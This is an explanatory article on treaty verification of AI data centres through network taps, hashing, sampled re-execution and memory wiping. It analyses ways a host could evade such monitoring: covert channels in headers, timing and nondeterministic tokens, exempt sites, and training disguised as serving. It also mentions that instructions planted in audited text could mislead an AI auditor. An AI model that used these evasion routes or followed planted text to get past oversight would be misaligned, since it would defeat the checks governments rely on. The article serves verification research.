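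Cankaya advises AI researchers to give very low priority to the old arms-control goal of building electronics that two rivals can both trust. Each side can instead rely only on its own computers, and the two sides can compare the outputs. Both sides then have to inspect only simple parts with no digital logic, such as glass fibres and enclosures.

### Following one request

Suppose Chinese inspectors monitor an American data centre, and a customer in Ohio asks the model there to summarise a lease. The request arrives encrypted. The host's equipment decrypts it and sends it towards the AI chips in packets. Each packet contains a piece of the request, called the payload, and a header with addresses and other delivery information.

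The packets then reach the monitoring gateway. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so a sender could hide a message in them. The gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers, it could hide its own messages there, so a device from each side commits to a number before either reveals its number, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds the packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.

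The inspector's network tap, inside the gateway, computes a hash of each group of payloads. It treats the lease request as part of one long stream that also includes file transfers and engineers' commands, and does not try to find where the request starts or ends. The model's answer passes through the same equipment on its way out. Only the hashes go to the inspector.

The fibre that carries the hashes runs through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that diverts part of the light to the host. The host therefore receives every bit that the inspector receives. It also has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and check that they match. Any piece of data has only one correct hash, so the tap cannot send the kind of hidden message that Simmons found in signatures.

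The light could still carry a secret message in small variations of timing or wavelength. The host removes these by passing the signal through its own relay, which converts the light to electricity and back. The relay could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the inspector's device. The tap sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a very precise time could also contain a message. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

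The host keeps the original traffic and lists what each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a hash covers 150 one-token packets. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. When the inspector challenges that hash, the host has to produce both.

Weeks later, the inspector picks the hash that covers the lease and sends this choice as a challenge over a one-way link into a guarded room in the data centre. The host supplies the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation, and three small clusters of computers in the room receive identical copies. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.

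Each cluster checks that the traffic matches the hash, reruns the model named on the lease and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then checks the exchange against the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list and whether the customer asked for help with something the agreement bans.

The clusters compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room. If all three classify the lease request as harmless, the message sent out may contain only the hash the inspector challenged. If they detect a violation, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The inspector never receives the lease, the summary or the model's weights.

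Re-execution needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to check completely. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side control its AI chips with a much simpler computer. This computer sends the chips the question but withholds the host's recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy the answer and has to do the calculation to produce a match.

Hashes can also reveal short messages, because short messages are easy to guess. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and use the results to identify each token sent. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing about 100 packets at once, which leaves far too many combinations to try.

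### Who can stop each part?

The table divides control of the system in the same way as the earlier discussion of ownership.

| Part | Who supplies it | Who inspects it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Inspector | Host recomputes its hashes; both check the cabling | Host, by cutting its power; inspector, if the traffic has to pass through it |
| Optical splitter | Either side | Both, if necessary by taking it to a laboratory | Host, by cutting the fibre |
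| Stored data | Host | Re-execution computers, after a challenge | Host, by deleting the data |
| Challenge | Inspector | Host monitors the one-way link | Host, by refusing to answer |
| Re-execution computers | Host, inspector and third party supply one cluster each | Each cluster's results go to the others for comparison | Any supplier, by making its cluster disagree; host, by cutting the power |
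| Outgoing link | Host supplies the relay | Inspector compares what enters the relay with what leaves it | Host, by cutting the link |

The host controls the building, so it can stop every part of the monitor, but the inspector would notice at once if the hashes stopped arriving or a challenge went unanswered.

Hosts should pay more attention to the inspector's power to stop the tap. A gateway that removes messages hidden in headers has to sit in the path of the traffic, so the data centre's service stops if the gateway fails. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* uses a hypothetical group of 256 AI chips that earns about $100,000 a day. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would lose about $78 million a day while offline. A host would want spare gateways, and probably the right to bypass a broken one under supervision. A passive tap, which only copies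 the light, avoids this risk but cannot remove the hidden messages.

The design also depends on ordinary physical security, because if the host ran one extra cable around the tap, the record would be incomplete even with correct hashes. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio signals or sounds and send the inspector only an alarm. Both sides would examine a random sample of the optical parts.

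### How many records are enough?

Re-executing everything would require a second data centre, so the inspector samples. Let f be the share of records that it challenges at random, v the number of records that contain a violation, and r the chance that the computers recognise a violation when they examine one. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f × r)ᵛ

Suppose the inspector challenges 0.1 per cent of records and the computers never miss a violation. With 5,000 violating records, the chance of detecting at least one is 99.3 per cent. With 500, it is 39 per cent. If the computers recognise a violation half the time, these figures fall to about 92 and 22 per cent. Better recognition therefore helps most against small violations, where the inspector may challenge only one violating record.

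A percentage can make this work look smaller than it is. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If an inspector checks 3,000 of those requests and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the requests broke the rules. But 0.1 per cent of 17 billion is 17 million requests. If only 5,000 requests broke the rules, 3,000 checks would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding any of them.

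To have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 5,000, the inspector would need 17 million checks a day. These would take about 0.1 per cent of the fleet's computing power if re-execution were as efficient as the original work, or 1 per cent if it were ten times less efficient. Either share seems acceptable for a treaty about dangerous technology. The sample size needed depends mainly on what the treaty bans. A large secret training programme would probably leave many violating records, whereas a propaganda campaign might need only a few hundred requests.

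False alarms also limit the size of the sample. If the computers wrongly flagged one harmless request in a million, 17 million checks a day would produce 17 false alarms, more than two rival governments could keep investigating every day for long.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded room, because the host could prove that it had run an approved model without giving the inspector's computer any of the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, they would rule out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent of requests, or nearly 5 million requests a day. But 17 million proofs a day would occupy about 158,000 of the fleet's 200,000 chips, and frontier models are much larger than the one in the test.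 At present, the proofs are better suited to detecting large violations than rare ones.

### What would it cost?

Monitoring the cables that leave the building looks cheap. Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Even with 100 times the expected traffic, they would cost about $885,000, compared with roughly $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

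Storage adds to the cost. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a host with 100,000 chips might have to store 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year, which would need about 22.5 million euros' worth of hard drives. They deliberately chose wasteful assumptions, so the real figure could be far lower. None of these estimates includes inspectors, guards or the re-execution room, which could easily cost more than the taps.

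Taps on the outside cables can't observe a computation whose results stay in the building. They mainly make it hard for the host to get the results out. For more protection, inspectors could also tap the internal links that connect the AI chips to one another and to storage. Cankaya estimates that this would add about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the cost of the data centre, depending on which links they tap.

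The fastest internal links carry far too much data to record in full. Cankaya suggests fitting a splitter to every optical link between groups of chips and having a switch select one link at a time at random. The host would not know which link the inspector was recording, so it could not confine a forbidden job to the unrecorded ones. Recording 0.01 per cent of this traffic for one group would still mean about 20 billion bits a second.

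This would leave gaps inside racks, where many chips communicate over copper wire. Electrical signals are harder to split than light, and tapping them would probably require help from the companies that make the switches. The gaps are growing as manufacturers connect more chips with copper. Some of Google's tightly connected groups contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model without sending anything over the links between groups.

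### How much of this exists?

Engineers already use many of the parts such a monitor would need. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of network taps to record trading, and military networks use specialised cards for secret traffic. Researchers at Rice University built a device that cleans packet headers at high speed, but its design depends on everyone trusting its owner. Cankaya would prefer a version with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody has made yet.

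Cankaya and colleagues tested their gateway only in a Python simulation. It handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre can carry 100 billion. Purpose-built hardware should be much faster, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. This device would show whether the parts work together, but not whether they could withstand a hostile government.

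*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two companies, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes with physical taps. Cankaya raises some seemingly mundane questions that remain open: how to power the inspector's equipment safely, how to install it, and where the inspector should receive the hashes. If the receiving point is outside the building, somebody has to guard the cable to it.

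Few people are working on these problems. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people met to agree on what to build. Participants thought that China had essentially no community of researchers working on AI treaty verification. The joint paper by Shih and colleagues shows that some Chinese researchers take part, but a treaty would need Chinese engineers to build and attack the equipment themselves.

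### A rival design that counts unexplained bits

In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the inspector asks how much of the information in the data centre's output cannot be explained by an approved computation, rather than whether the host's record is exactly right. A secret project has to get its results out of the data centre, so a low limit on unexplained output also limits what the project can deliver.

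The calculation uses a standard measure of information. If an approved model, given the recorded inputs, would produce the recorded token with probability p, the unexplained information in that token is:

−log₂(p) bits

A token with a probability of 50 per cent could hide one bit of information, but at 99 per cent this falls to about 0.015 bits, so a million such tokens could hide less than two kilobytes. The host can therefore pass even if re-execution is slightly inexact, as long as the total that could be hidden stays small.

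All traffic passes through the inspector's device, which commits to it in encrypted form. When the inspector challenges an output, the host can repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector can repeat it inside an enclosure that the host controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. As in Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

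The limit works well against a host that wants to smuggle out a newly trained model, because a frontier model's weights are very large. But it is much less useful against banned uses of an approved model. If an official asks the approved model for 500 fake news articles, every word will match what that model is expected to produce. The inspector would need another way to screen the requests, as in Cankaya's system.

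For that screening, Cankaya expects to use AI models to read the sampled exchanges inside the guarded room. One experimental system lets its AI auditor return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much information it can leak. But the text it reads might contain instructions meant to mislead it. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as propaganda before they could test whether the auditor recognises it.

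### When the same computation gives a different answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

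AI chips perform vast numbers of additions and round the results, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order can depend on how many customers' requests the chips process together. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which token comes next, and the rest of the answer then changes too. An honest host could fail a check that requires an exact match for this reason alone.

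If the inspector tolerates small differences, a dishonest host can use them to carry information, much as a plant operator could exploit the errors in a plutonium detector. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with a good statistical check, the host could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could carry 40 million bits a second, enough in the worst case to send out a terabyte of model weights in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues regard this as by far the largest remaining leak through their gateway.

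The remedy is to make the calculation repeat exactly. Cankaya would require the host to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes constantly during normal service. With this information, the inspector's computer can reproduce the order of the additions, even on a different type of chip.

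Cankaya has done this in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has published software that makes a frontier model's calculations repeatable with little reported loss of speed. This therefore looks easier than proving that a chip contains no hidden switch. But hosts change their software often, and every change would have to keep the calculations exactly repeatable.

### Encrypted traffic

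The host can answer a challenge only if it has readable data. When it encrypts traffic with its own keys, it can store the keys and supply them once they are no longer in use. Confidential computing makes this much harder, because the shielded part of the chip hides the keys from the host too.

A system that protects customers from the host could therefore stop the host from proving what it did. Cankaya notes that Nvidia plans to encrypt more of the traffic between its chips, while Google, Amazon and AMD have not encrypted the links between theirs. An agreement could require unencrypted traffic at each tap, but customers would lose some protection against the host. The parties could also run the checks inside the shielded chips, but the inspector would again have to trust the vendor.

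Cankaya argues that the taps themselves could protect customers, because they would record a host sending customer data out of the building. The record might expose a theft afterwards, but it would not stop an employee from reading a conversation on a screen inside the building.

### Undeclared sites and military work

The gateway covers only the data centres that inspectors know about, and Cankaya and colleagues' design does not include a search for others. Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of six layers of verification. The other two technical layers are security features in the AI chips and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

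Separate layers of detection help most when each is weak. In the example with 500 violating records, the taps had a 39 per cent chance of finding one. An independent one-in-three chance that an employee reported the project would raise the chance of detection to about 60 per cent. Employees might also know about a second building that has no taps. But a government that can hide a building may also be able to frighten its staff into silence, in which case the layers would be less independent than this calculation assumes.

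The limits of the guarded room are much clearer when the monitored chips do military work. If an army used them to plan operations, random challenges would bring those plans into a room containing the enemy's computer. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from this room could matter. A single bit could reveal, for example, whether an attack will happen this week.

Governments would probably ask to exempt military data centres. An exemption would protect military plans but give the host a place to put a banned project. The parties might compromise by limiting the number of exempt chips and measuring only coarse signs of their use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computing a host could hide behind a given record of power use, but leaves open how well such measurements work against an operator trying to deceive the inspector.

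The taps would also do little to help inspectors verify compliance with the American and Chinese presidents' agreement on military AI. Inspectors could find the model's recommendation in the traffic, but they would need other evidence that an officer had considered it and made the decision.

### Whose fault was it?

Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can fail. If the host cannot produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that do not match it, the host has failed the challenge outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating.

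The inspector could cause a disagreement deliberately. Its cluster might return a wrong verdict whenever it found a particular secret, and the inspector would learn from the missing result that the secret was there. Cankaya estimates that each such fault could leak one bit, and suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults. A low limit protects the host's secrets, but it also makes it more likely that ordinary computer faults could be mistaken for spying.

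Hardware fails often enough to make this a practical problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate, from the failures Meta reported while training its Llama 3 model, that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Some of these would interrupt answers halfway through. Inspectors would need to measure the normal failure rate during a trial period, before either side had much reason to cheat, and then look for changes.

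The third party's cluster could help narrow down the source of a dispute. If its results match those from the host's cluster, investigators would examine the inspector's cluster first. But two clusters can share a software error, so agreement between them is evidence that the third is wrong but doesn't prove it.

### Plan A and its critics

Plan A, the international plan in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 work, includes network taps. One aim is to let monitored data centres run existing models while preventing them from training new ones. Plan A combines taps and re-execution with limits on communication between racks, regular memory wipes, and possibly zero-knowledge proofs.

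The communication limits work like the slow links that Scher and Thiergart described, which can carry a model's answers but not the data that racks must exchange to train it. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending an update of one byte for each of a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours. In normal training, racks might exchange such an update every few seconds.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea on two machines with two AI chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They suggested limiting this traffic to 1 megabyte a second. Image generation peaked fairly close to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second. A training method designed to communicate less often cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its occasional bursts still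 went far over the limit.

The results support the basic idea, but four chips don't represent a frontier data centre well. The host also ran the monitoring software on its own machines, which made the readings "trivially spoofable", as Sarbakysh and Moskvin admit. A treaty version would need a limit that the inspector could enforce or check with its own equipment.

Memory wiping is meant to stop a host from gradually building up a new model inside a rack. The inspector fills the memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random locations and times the replies. A host that had kept other data there could not answer correctly in time. Cankaya expects wiping to take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of chips, and hours for its solid-state drives. In Amodo's first experiments, wiping a whole rack apparently took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes that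 the host might be able to use.

One criticism is that training and use have become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and then learns from the best ones. Producing these answers looks much like serving customers, and the host could do the learning on a smaller set of chips elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably work around the restrictions because existing prototypes leave too much slack.

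The same article suggests that tougher measures could probably gain at least a year if governments adopted them early enough. These include making the host account for more than 95 per cent of its computing and wiping memory every few minutes. Amodo's figure of 24 hours is far longer than that, although racks without solid-state drives would be much quicker to wipe.

Hidden chips also limit what Plan A can achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that, optimistically, only 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power might remain unmonitored. In that case, slowing training on the monitored chips by more than a factor of 1,000 would add little benefit, because the hidden chips could then do more training than all the monitored ones. If 1 per cent remained hidden, slowing training by more than a factor of 100 would add little.

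A broader objection is that schemes like this still require trust in the host's declarations, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Even with split control of the processors, the host has to declare its data centres, people have to check the cables, and somebody has to decide whether a failed check was an accident.

The scheme reduces how much each side has to take on trust. It helps most with declarations about work inside a monitored building, because the inspector can test the host's list against hashes that the host can no longer change. It helps much less with declarations about which buildings exist. Cankaya suggests that the host could insist on teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which would make bribery or spying harder but not impossible.

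The reply is weakest on disputes. Three computers can show that a recorded answer does not match the repeated one, but the host can then blame a faulty chip. Both governments would have to accept someone's judgement about that chip, possibly while each suspected the other of gaining a decisive lead in AI.
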